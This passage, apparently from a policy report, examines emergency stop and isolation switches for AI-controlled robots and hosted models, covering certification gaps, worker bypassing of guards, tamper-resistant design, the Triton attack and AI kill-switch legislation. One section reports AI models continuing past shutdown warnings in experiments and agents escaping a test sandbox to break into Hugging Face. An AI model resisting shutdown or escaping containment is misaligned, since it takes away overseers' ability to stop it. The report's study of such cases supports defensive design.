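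No certification scheme specifically for AI isolation switches appears to exist as of late 2026. A scheme would need an agreed definition of what the switch must disconnect, a set of tests, and assessors qualified to run them. These are available for a single robot. A laboratory could certify the button and its circuit to ISO 13849, assess the battery and radio disconnection as separate functions, and repeat the tests while the computer issues hostile commands. Hosted models lack even an agreed definition. A laboratory could certify each breaker in a data centre without showing that the service stops, since failover may restart it in another country.

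### What a certificate leaves open

The assessor examines a sample in a laboratory, so the certificate doesn't show that the product was later installed correctly. An electrician might wire both channels of a certified button to the same terminal, so that a single fault disables both, or warehouse staff might place the button behind a stack of pallets. When a company combines several machines into one line, EU law treats the line as a single machine, whose stop controls must also halt any related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. The certificates for the separate machines don't show that the line meets this requirement.

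In the EU, anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the maker's duties and must assess the machine again, unless they are a private person modifying it for their own use. A modification is substantial only if the maker did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that alter the safety controls or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

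A warehouse might replace its robots' planning model with one that takes corners closer to people. If the robots then need an extra scanner connected to their safety controls, the warehouse legally becomes their manufacturer, but not if the existing scanner is good enough. Model updates that the original maker planned for from the start do not count as substantial modifications. A hosted model can therefore be changed remotely, even overnight, without anyone having to reassess the robot.

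The EU requires machines to record changes to their installed software and to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. These records help investigators after an accident, but they don't help much with a hosted model, because that software is not installed on the machine.

An EU type-examination certificate lasts at most five years. Its expiry affects what the maker can sell, but robots already in use can keep operating. Their reliability depends on the owner's proof tests. EU law requires makers to design machines so that users can test the safety functions where applicable, and to supply any special equipment needed for the tests, but makers can't force owners to carry them out.

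Makers have to consider misuse that they can reasonably predict, such as someone riding on a cart robot, but they can hardly test for every site where a second-hand robot might be used. A robot certified for a flat warehouse floor may end up on a hospital ramp, where it needs stronger brakes than its maker calculated.

Deliberate circumvention can cause more stop failures than all the faults in the calculation. A worker who is tired of false stops can bridge the button's contacts with two short pieces of wire, and both channels will appear healthy. The EU requires evidence of interference with software and with hardware that gives access to it, but a wire across two terminals may leave no record. Circumvention is also excluded from *λ*, which counts only faults. If workers have disabled the stop on one robot in a hundred, the average chance that a robot's stop fails is at least 1 per cent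 across the fleet, about 40 times the calculated figure for the two-channel design.

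## Who disables safety devices, and how designs resist it

Workers who bypass safety devices usually want to finish a job. An outside attacker may want the machine to do damage, and AI software might bypass a stop simply because stopping would leave its task unfinished. Most of the evidence is about workers, and much of it comes from German factories.

### How often workers bypass guards

Researchers have studied guards more closely than stop buttons. A guard is a barrier, such as a fence or door, that keeps people away from moving parts. Many guard doors have an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when the door opens and keeps it from restarting until the door closes.

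The best-known figure comes from a 2006 study of German metalworking firms by the accident insurers' umbrella body, now part of DGUV. It estimated that people had bypassed about 37 per cent of protective devices, permanently or temporarily. This was an average of estimates from 940 people, although *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from DGUV, later presented it as a finding about the machines themselves. About 65 per cent of those asked were inspectors or safety professionals, and the rest were people from companies who were attending training courses. The companies' own safety professionals gave a lower figure, just under a third. The researchers ruled out a full count as too expensive, because it would have meant inspecting some 133,000 firms. They couldn't use accident statistics instead, because these didn't record whether someone had bypassed a device.

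Sixteen years later, Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, still called it the only systematic investigation of the subject. DGUV's newer survey, from 2020 to 2022, was a short questionnaire. Its 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, estimated that people bypass safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, 17.2 per cent for particular tasks and 10 per cent permanently.

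The drop from 37 to 27 per cent doesn't show progress, because the first survey asked about devices, while the second asked about machines and covered many more industries. The closest comparison would be with the newer estimate for wood and metal firms, which is 39.6 per cent in the English edition and 29.6 per cent in the German one, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*. One of the two must be a mistake, so it is unclear from the surveys whether bypassing in metalworking has declined. Most respondents (57 per cent) thought that bypassing in general had become rarer over ten years, and 18.5 per cent thought it had become more common. DGUV recruited them partly through trade fairs and social media, so they may not be typical.

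These figures apply only loosely to stop buttons, which neither headline estimate counts separately. In the newer survey, 45 per cent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards such as interlocked doors. Only 15 per cent said the same of devices such as light barriers and two-hand controls. DGUV attributes the difference to these devices getting in the way less. An emergency stop button gets in the way even less, since nobody touches it on a normal day. A laser scanner that halts a warehouse robot many times a shift is more like an interlocked door.

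### Speed, visibility and the boss

For the 2006 study, inspectors also filled in a detailed questionnaire whenever they found a bypassed device on a routine visit or staff pointed one out, which produced 202 cases. The researchers acknowledged that this method favours visible bypasses over those hidden in software, but the cases show what people were trying to achieve by bypassing devices.

About a quarter of the operators wanted to work faster. Others wanted to see the work better, clear faults more efficiently or set the machine up more quickly. Respondents rated a restricted view as the worst drawback of the safety devices, ahead of slower work and interruptions to the process. In about 9 per cent of cases the operator said the job required the bypass. This may be true, because 30 to 40 per cent of the machines bypassed for automatic running or setting-up had no safe way to do the task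 with the device working.

More than half of the machines were relatively modern, dating from 1995 or later. The tasks involved were similar in the newer survey, where 63 per cent of respondents named fault-finding and fault clearance, 52 per cent setting-up and 51 per cent repair. All of these require someone to watch a moving part from close by, which the guard prevents.

In more than two thirds of the 202 cases, a bypass made for one of these tasks was still in place when the machine went back to automatic running. About 5 per cent of the operators did not know they were working at a bypassed machine.

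Those who did know were rarely worried. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators rated the added danger at 2.5 on average, while inspectors and safety professionals rated it at 4.2. The researchers believe this is because someone who has worked at a bypassed machine a thousand times without an accident concludes that it is safe. The 202 machines had 27 accidents and 13 near misses on record, though the bypass did not necessarily cause each one.

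Managers often knew about the bypassing, and firms tolerated it in nearly 60 per cent of the 2006 cases. In the newer survey, half the respondents knew of a bypass that a superior also knew about. Where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines were affected, against 22.9 per cent elsewhere. In those workplaces, 36.8 per cent of respondents reported an accident caused by bypassing, against 17.9 per cent elsewhere. DGUV takes this as evidence of how much managers influence their staff. Some of the gap probably has other causes, though managers' attitudes very likely matter too. Bypassing was both more common and more tolerated at small firms than at large ones, and a respondent can know of a tolerated bypass only at a firm where a bypass has happened. Otto calls supervisors the best protection until every workplace has safeguards that are both easy to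 use and hard to bypass.

In 19 of the 202 cases, the maker's own service or installation staff had shown the customer how to bypass the device. One in five respondents to the newer survey had seen a maker's employees do it on site, mostly during installation and test runs.

### Removing the reason first

ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks, has a chapter headed "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat". The designer first works out whether people would gain anything by bypassing the device, then changes the machine to remove that gain, and finally adds obstacles to counter any remaining temptation. A DGUV checklist gives companies the same order. If there is an incentive to bypass the device, they should question whether it suits the job and improve the design with the maker. They should make the device harder to bypass only if no other protective measure can replace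 it.

To find the incentives for disabling a safety device, the designer goes through every task in every operating mode, including cleaning, setting up and clearing jams, and asks two questions. Can a person do the task with the device working, and would disabling the device make the task quicker, easier or more visible? The people who will use the machine can answer these questions best, and DGUV guidance recommends involving them once the maker has a protection concept. In more than half of the 2006 cases, the company had ignored its operators' wishes when it bought the machine.

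Rough arithmetic shows why the order matters. Suppose a robot's scanner mistakes hanging plastic film for a person six times a shift, and each time a worker spends two minutes walking over to reset it. The resets take 12 minutes a shift. The bypasses in the 2006 study took about 12 minutes on average to make, so one would save that much time in a single shift. If the maker redesigned the device so that a bypass took two hours, workers would still recover the time in ten shifts. If the maker instead cut the false stops to one every ten shifts, even a 12-minute bypass would take 60 shifts to save the time spent making it, and hardly anyone would bother.

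When a task requires an open guard, the usual solution is a special operating mode. The worker selects it with a key, and the machine then moves only slowly and only while the worker holds down a handheld switch. Many of these switches have three positions. The machine moves only in the middle one, so it stops if the worker lets go or clenches the switch in fright. This lets the worker watch the tool up close with protection suited to the task. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), an article in a German newsletter on safety standards, attributes much bypassing to machines that lack a safe way to do such jobs.

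If the isolation switch on an AI-controlled robot also cuts power to the on-board computer, and the computer takes ten minutes to restart and find its position, staff will avoid using the switch to clear a jam. They may instead reach into the robot with the power on. A switch that isolates the motors but leaves the computer running would remove that temptation, provided the motor isolation is good enough for the work.

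### Obstacles, seals and logs

Where people still have some incentive to disable a switch, designers can put it out of reach, shield its wiring and use fixings that ordinary tools won't undo. They can also use coding on a guard door. The actuator (the part fixed to the door) carries a code, for instance in a radio tag, and the sensor on the frame accepts only a matching code. ISO 14119 classes coding as low-level if there are up to nine possible codes, medium-level from 10 to 1,000 and high-level above that. More possible codes make it less likely that an actuator made for one door will work with the sensor on another. Coding doesn't help with an emergency stop button, which has no separate part to match.

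Trapped keys use a mechanical sequence instead. A worker can remove the key from the power switch only by switching the power off, and needs that key to open the guard. While the guard is open, its lock holds the key, so nobody can turn the power back on. A worker who climbs inside can take a second key, which does the same job as a personal padlock on a supply isolator. The 2024 edition of ISO 14119 adds detailed requirements for these systems, including rules on copying keys. They suit a fenced area where robots work or recharge, because the sequence needs no software, but are less useful for a robot that roams a building.

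Other measures only reveal interference. The simplest form of tamper evidence is a numbered seal across a cover, which breaks when someone opens the cover. The seal works only if somebody checks its number against a written record, because a replacement looks much like the original. Announced inspections are a weak test for a bypass that staff can undo quickly, because staff may restore the device before the inspector arrives and disable it again afterwards. Staff could quickly undo the bypass in more than 90 per cent of the 2006 cases.

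A log is harder to prepare for than an inspection. The safety controller can record the time of each stop, reset, mode change and cover opening. On an AI-controlled robot, the log should be stored where neither the planner nor the operator can edit it, because otherwise it is weak evidence of what either of them did. Someone also has to read the log. If it shows 40 protective stops a day in one aisle, the manager can see where someone is likely to bypass a safety device next, which may be more useful than proof of an earlier bypass.

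Controllers can do some of this reading automatically with plausibility checks, which compare a signal with what the machine is doing. A press that workers load by hand should show its door opening once per part. If it has made 50 parts and the door signal hasn't changed, either the sensor has failed or someone has interfered with it. An emergency stop button gives no such regular signal, so the owner has to create one. Staff might press every robot's button at the start of each week, and the controller would check that both channels open.

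If a check fails, the controller can refuse to start the machine the next time. This is usually better than halting in the middle of a task, which could leave a load hanging or a robot in a doorway. It also gives the owner a strong reason to repair the device, but staff may bypass a check that raises false alarms. A sensible design might have the controller warn staff first and refuse to start only if nobody has dealt with the problem by the next shift.

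When DGUV's 2020–2022 survey asked which measures helped most, 72 per cent of respondents chose "intelligent" safeguards, a group that included controls that detect a bypass and cameras that distinguish people from machinery. About 54 per cent chose devices harder to bypass, and 42 per cent chose devices easier to use. DGUV didn't test any of the measures, so these figures reflect only opinions about what works. The cameras would also raise the certification problems of using AI for a safety function.

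### What a bypass does to the certified figure

The two-channel stop in the certification example had a calculated chance of failing of about 0.025 per cent, or roughly one emergency in 4,000, not counting interference. If *p* is the calculated figure and *q* is the share of the time that someone has bypassed the stop, the chance that it is unavailable in an emergency is:

*U* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*

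If *q* is 1 per cent, *U* is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00025, or about 0.01025, so the stop is unavailable about 41 times as often as its certificate implies.

| Share of time bypassed | Chance that the stop is unavailable | Compared with the certificate | SIL band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 in 4,000 | Same | SIL 3 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 800 | 5 times | SIL 2 |
| 1% | 1 in 98 | 41 times | SIL 1 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 401 times | Just outside SIL 1 |

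Better components barely change this. Even if the circuit were perfect (*p* = 0), the stop in the third row would still be unavailable one time in 100. A second channel doesn't help either, because a person who wants the machine to keep running will disable both.

The last row uses the share of machines that DGUV's respondents thought were permanently bypassed. That share should not be applied directly to emergency stops, for which no comparable estimate exists. But even a bypass rate of 0.1 per cent, a hundredth of that share, would lower the stop from SIL 3 to SIL 2.

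The formula also assumes that emergencies are equally likely at any time. They probably aren't, because people tend to bypass devices just before putting their hands near moving parts. If the stop were bypassed only 1 per cent of the time, but a fifth of all emergencies happened during that time, it would fail in at least one emergency in five.

Frequent checks greatly reduce the time a bypassed stop stays out of action. Suppose someone disables the stop on each robot once every ten years on average and leaves it disabled until the next check. With yearly checks, a bypass lasts about six months on average, so the stop is out of action about 5 per cent of the time. Weekly checks cut that to about 0.1 per cent, and daily checks to about 0.014 per cent, which is below the certified failure rate. No company will send an inspector to every robot every day, but a controller could run a simple check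 whenever the robot leaves its charger.

### The attack on a plant's safety controllers

Making a safety device pleasant to use does not stop someone who wants the machine to be dangerous. In 2017, attackers used malware now known as Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were separate from the ones that ran the plant and were meant to shut it down if conditions became dangerous. According to the US Justice Department, the attackers designed the malware to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice.

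No injuries were reported. The controllers were fail-safe, so the fault interrupted production and prompted an investigation. If the malware had worked as intended, operators would not have discovered that they had no protection until they needed it.

In October 2020 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Russian government research institute that it linked to the malware. A US grand jury indicted a programmer at the institute in June 2021 for conspiring and attempting to damage an energy facility, and for conspiring to commit computer fraud. The Justice Department made the indictment public in March 2022. He does not appear to have stood trial, and Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens.

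The safety controllers were computers that someone could reprogram. A simple relay has no program to change, so it is a good choice for the final cut of power on a robot. A process plant can't rely on relays alone, because a safe shutdown may depend on hundreds of readings and a set order of steps. Some safety controllers therefore have a physical key switch that blocks changes to their program unless a person at the cabinet turns it. If the owner keeps the key locked away, a remote attacker needs help from someone inside the plant to change the program.

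Attackers can also disable more safety devices at once than workers can. If workers bypass the stop on one robot in a hundred, the other 99 still have a working stop. An attacker who can change one robot's safety settings over the network can probably change them on all hundred, and can choose when to do it. The stops' average unavailability over a year might be 1 per cent in both cases, so this average is a poor guide to the damage an attack could do.

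### When the software gets round the stop

In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, first published in 2025 and revised in 2026, some AI models kept working on a list of maths problems after a warning that the next step would shut them down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the experiments used a single task with no serious harm at stake. Thorstad also says that when the models were explicitly told to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from one model, and that a Google DeepMind team eliminated the behaviour in three models by making the instructions clearer.

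Thorstad is right that this is thin evidence for predicting what models would do in a catastrophe. Someone designing a stop for a warehouse robot needs less evidence. It's enough to know that software has sometimes continued past a stop that consisted of a program and an instruction, and that whether it did so depended on the instruction's wording.

Perez recounts a more recent case outside such experiments. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test of hacking skills, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, and the agents seem to have been looking for information about how it was scored rather than trying to avoid shutdown, but they still got past barriers meant to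 contain them. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences, without knowing where it came from.

One response is to train models to accept being stopped, but Thorstad argues that the methods proposed for this tend to make the models perform worse. A contact in the motor circuit does not have this effect. It needs extra hardware and causes some false stops, but engineers know how to measure both.

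The software therefore must not be able to alter the stop or anything that supports it. On a warehouse robot, that includes the reset, the speed limit, the maintenance mode and the log. In a data centre, the AI should have no access to the system that recloses the breakers, and a padlock on an open breaker keeps it open more reliably than a password. An assessor can check each of these by tracing the wires and network connections.

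An AI planner that is physically separated from a safety device can still weaken its protection by giving staff a reason to disable it. A company might train a robot's planner to maximise deliveries per hour, and the planner might learn to pass close to people because the shorter path is usually faster. The safety scanner would then stop the robot more often, and the workers who have to reset it would have a reason to disable the scanner. This could happen without the planner having anything like an intention to resist. A manager could catch the problem by comparing the number of protective stops before and after each model update.

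## What AI laws require of stop mechanisms

Machinery law generally requires the manufacturer of a warehouse robot to fit an emergency stop and show that it works. AI laws are newer, cover hosted models as well as machines, and require much less. Some require a company to keep the ability to stop its system, and some let officials order a stop, but almost none require anyone to prove that the stop works.

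Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, from statutes to company policies, and found a binding stop requirement in seven: the EU's AI Act, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian law on labelling AI content. Only the requirements in the AI Act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law apply to a running system. The other four require a halt to a service or to a customer's use of it. The Californian law, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling. No instrument in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply.

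The figure of seven in forty slightly understates how much the law requires. Perez counts thirteen similar state laws on companion chatbots separately, and treating them as one entry would reduce the total to 28. The forty also include company policies and international principles, which could not have contained a binding duty. Perez leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, where a rule about a physical stop is most likely to appear.

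### The capacity to stop

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, in policing or to keep an electricity supply safe. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider (usually the developer) to build such a system so that the person overseeing it can halt it in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". A button on a screen would satisfy this, because the Act does not require the button to disconnect anything. The Act also does not define "safe state", so if AI controls the pumps in a water network, the provider has to decide whether a halt means stopping the pumps or handing them to an operator.

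Article 26(5) covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If a deployer has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Perez points out that the provider writes those instructions, and that the deployer may have no independent way to discover the danger. The duty also applies only to the deployer's own use, so if one hospital suspends a diagnostic system, other hospitals can keep using it until the provider or an authority acts.

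Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed both until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Machines such as the warehouse robot come under the Machinery Regulation instead.

Montana came close to requiring a shutdown capability for AI that controls critical infrastructure, but legislators removed the requirement before they passed the law. The January 2025 bill would have required private operators to be able to shut the AI down and return to human control, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)*. The bill's title then included the words "requiring shutdown capabilities", as the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) shows. Amendments replaced "shutdown capabilities"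 with "a risk management policy", and the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still describes the law as "requiring shutdowns".

The rule is now in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). After deploying the AI, the operator must write a reasonable policy, considering guidance such as the risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency. The law doesn't require a way to disengage or deactivate the AI, but NIST's framework recommends one, so a careful operator might install it. The wording was unchanged in August 2026, and the Montana legislature's next regular session is in January 2027.

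The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop inference (running the model to produce output), cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It would cover a system only if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

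For a hosted model, software can carry out all four actions. A company could shut the system down by opening circuit breakers, but the bill does not require this or mention chips or power supplies. The bill also relies on the company controlling the relevant copies of the model, which it would not do if someone had stolen the weights.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Lieu will be in the leadership of a Democratic House. It would still need the president's signature, and Donald Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations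 are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### The power to order a stop

Since 2020, South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has let the head of any central government agency ask a developer or provider to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the act only lets the science minister recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company could receive a shutdown request without ever having been required to build the function. South Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

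Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, comes closer to combining a duty on companies with a power for the state. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can require them to suspend or recall it. China's 2026 rules on humanlike chatbots let regulators order a provider to stop its service and fine it up to 200,000 yuan (under $30,000) if a violation has harmed someone's life or health.

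In the EU, no official can press the stop button that article 14 requires. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and the Commission can do the same with a general-purpose model. A recall can include disabling a system already in use, but the company may have up to 15 working days to act, a deadline better suited to defective products than to emergencies.

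The United States has no law that gives officials a general power to stop an AI system. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages. The public model, Fable 5, was back worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block a known way around its safeguards.

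The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a system after a "covered incident". These include interference with a shutdown command, a system that hides its actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. The company would carry out the order itself, and the government would have no switch of its own and no direct access to the servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains.

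In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but it might not have applied to either. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast notes that the break-in began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that breaking into a real company is no longer a test, but the model was still unreleased. In Anthropic's case, the government cited a weakness in the safeguards, which the bill does not list as an incident.

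Another federal bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write guidance on finding and controlling AI agents. ITPro reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September, and that Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced a separate House bill of the same name eight days later. Neither bill appears to have become law.

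The proposal with the clearest physical element is an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Labour MP Alex Sobel and the campaign group ControlAI drafted it with the support of more than ten MPs. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it would let a minister order data centres in the UK to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. It would not cover models that serve British users from data centres abroad, such as those in Ireland or Virginia. As of December 2026, it was unclear whether Parliament had accepted the amendment.

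California may act sooner. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a panel of experts to study an emergency shutoff, two years after he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The panel's report, published on 18 November, recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with the legislature, which was due to return on 7 December.

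Congress could still limit what California does. As introduced, the Frontier Act would bar states from adding duties on audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its sponsors released a summary in which stricter state laws would stand, but Broadband Breakfast found no new bill text a week later.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Requires a physical cut? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
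| EU AI Act, articles 14 and 26 | Passed, not yet applicable | No | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Korea's informatization act | In force | No | None in the shutdown clause |
| Korea's AI act | In force | No | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | In force | No | None apparent |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | In committee in late November | No | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day under the emergency-order subsection |
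| US AI Emergency Button Act | Apparently not passed | Unclear | Unclear |
| UK data-centre amendment | Outcome unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| California's report | Recommendations only | Not specified | None yet |

The penalties in the AI Kill Switch Act are civil, so nobody would go to prison under it. The higher rate applies to any violation of the emergency subsection, including failure to preserve the model's weights and operating records. A company that stopped its model promptly but deleted the records could still face $20 million a day.

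### Proof that the stop works

None of these measures sets a maximum failure rate for the stop mechanism, as functional safety standards do for robots, or a time limit for halting the system. The AI Act requires the provider to assess the system's oversight measures in a technical file. Authorities can restrict or recall a system that has no such file, but the file can describe a stop button that nobody has tested under realistic conditions.

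The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to confirm that it had complied with an emergency order, and officials would verify this through audits, operating data or site visits. These checks are a sensible way to catch a company that falsely claims to have stopped, but they come too late to reveal a faulty switch before it is needed. The bill also excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. On a plain reading, a company whose shutdown failed during an emergency could fix the fault four weeks later and owe nothing.

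California's panel goes further and recommends that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut a model down. Random Lengths News describes this as a requirement for "verified risk-containment protocols". Switching off one idle copy could demonstrate very little. A useful test would start with the service running at full load in every region, with failover and automatic restarts on, and measure how long requests keep succeeding after someone gives the shutdown order.

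Many organisations that use AI agents could not meet even a modest requirement for a stop mechanism. Kiteworks, a security software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, ITPro reports. Kiteworks sells products to such organisations, which is a reason for some caution about the figure, though the company had forecast only 60 per cent.

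### What the incident record adds

Perez took the incidents in his study from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and used two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to code them. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases he kept.

The definition of a stop is strict. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child in a California mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop, because the harm was already over.

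Institutions did most of the stopping in the other 241 cases. Companies withdrew or suspended 76 systems, agencies halted 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud companies 34. A technical cut-off inside the system accounted for only 32. Of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have used an existing stop in 340. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, and Perez recorded what was missing:

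| Cases | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All 632 | 506 | 126 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |

The figures for physical harm give only weak support to a law requiring isolation switches. Of the 51 technical gaps, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Only 15 involved vehicles and nine involved robots. Perez's two illustrations are the mall robot and a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Both machines lacked a way to detect the hazard in time, so nothing would have triggered a switch, however reliable.

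The legal figure is also less reliable than it looks. One coding rule automatically assigned deepfakes and other AI-generated content on platforms to the legal column, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. The two models' codes matched on how a system stopped in 80 per cent of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez re-examined 24 difficult cases where the codes had matched and changed five. He also had not planned the breakdown by type of harm and autonomy in advance.

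Stops that prevent harm rarely make the news, so the database probably understates how often people stop AI systems. Perez's finding that most recorded stops came from institutions rather than built-in switches seems more reliable, and it better supports giving someone legal authority to act.

### Emergency powers and their risks

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that the government should settle its powers before a crisis. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for the bill, says no law now guarantees that a company can shut its system down. The June episode strengthens their case, because officials who wanted to restrict two models had to use an export law, disclosed no specific security finding, and cut off American users they had not targeted. Anthropic disputed the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through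 a fair statutory process.

The same episode shows that a shutdown can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that businesses could lose workflows overnight if officials trigger a switch too readily. Smaller companies may suffer most because they are more likely to depend on a single model. To limit such harm, the AI Kill Switch Act allows lesser steps, such as slowing the system or suspending one pattern of use, and requires officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the rules.

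Failover makes the balance worse, because a partial shutdown can disrupt customers without stopping the system. Suppose an order would cost everyone who relies on the system an amount *C*, the system would do harm *H* if it is truly dangerous, and the order has a chance *s* of stopping it in time. The order is worth giving only if the chance *p* that the system is dangerous is high enough:

*p* > *C* / (*s* × *H*)

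In an invented example, a shutdown would cost $500 million and prevent $10 billion in harm. If officials are certain that the shutdown order will work, they need to be only 5 per cent sure that the harm would otherwise occur to justify giving it. They need to be 10 per cent sure if the order has an even chance of working, and 50 per cent sure if it has a one-in-ten chance. A threat to many lives would lower these thresholds a great deal. Testing the stop mechanism beforehand can give officials more confidence that it will work, which makes it reasonable to use it on weaker evidence when they have only hours to decide.

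Under the bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, which stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. Perez notes that the order has no expiry date and that the bill sets no conditions for switching the system back on. He proposes short orders that state their reasons, name who may certify that it is safe to resume, and lapse unless officials renew them on fresh evidence.

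Perez wants the recipient of a stop command to check who sent it and whether that person has authority to give it, because a false order could come from an impostor or a mistaken official. The check would use equipment that the AI cannot influence. This is harder to arrange for a network of companies than for a red button, which anyone beside the robot may press. Perez also proposes that, wherever an AI agent controls physical equipment, the law require a marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or technical knowledge.

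## What a law against disabling a safety device must define

The AI Kill Switch Act and similar measures put duties on companies, so a warehouse worker who uses wire to bypass a robot's stop button would probably commit no offence under any of them. Older laws punish people who disable safety devices in factories, on locomotives and in road vehicles, whether or not AI controls the machine. The wording of these laws varies widely, and it determines who is guilty when a device is disabled.

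In Britain, section 8 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* forbids anyone to "intentionally or recklessly interfere with or misuse" anything provided for health, safety or welfare under health and safety law. Italy and Germany have general offences in their criminal codes. The United States has narrower rules for locomotives, vehicle emission controls, and the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software.

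| Law | Least blameworthy state of mind that suffices | Repair exception in the text | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 8 | Recklessness | None | Two years in prison and an unlimited fine |
| Italy, penal code, article 437 | Intent | None | Five years in prison, or ten if a disaster or injury follows |
| Germany, criminal code, section 145(2) | Knowledge | None | Two years in prison |
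| US locomotive rules, 49 CFR part 218 | Wilfulness for the person who disables the device | None for repair, but a list of permitted shutdowns | Civil penalty and a ban from safety-related railway work |
| US Clean Air Act, emissions tampering | Knowledge, once the vehicle has been sold | Yes | Civil penalty of $2,500 for most people and $25,000 for makers and dealers who tamper, before inflation |
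| US copyright statute, section 1201 | None for a civil claim; wilfulness and a motive of gain for a crime | Temporary exemptions | Five years in prison and $500,000 for a first crime |

The British maximum comes from Schedule 3A to the 1974 act. Parliament added that schedule in a 2008 act, which made prison a possible sentence for most health and safety offences, according to the 2008 act's *Explanatory Notes*.

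### The device and the act

Section 8 defines the protected device by its purpose, so it covers a stop button, a guard, a laser scanner and the padlock on an isolator. But if a company fits a breaker in a data centre to stop a hosted model from committing fraud, disabling it might not breach section 8, because the breaker protects money rather than health. Germany's offence is wider in one respect, because it covers protective devices against accidents or danger to the public anywhere, including outside work.

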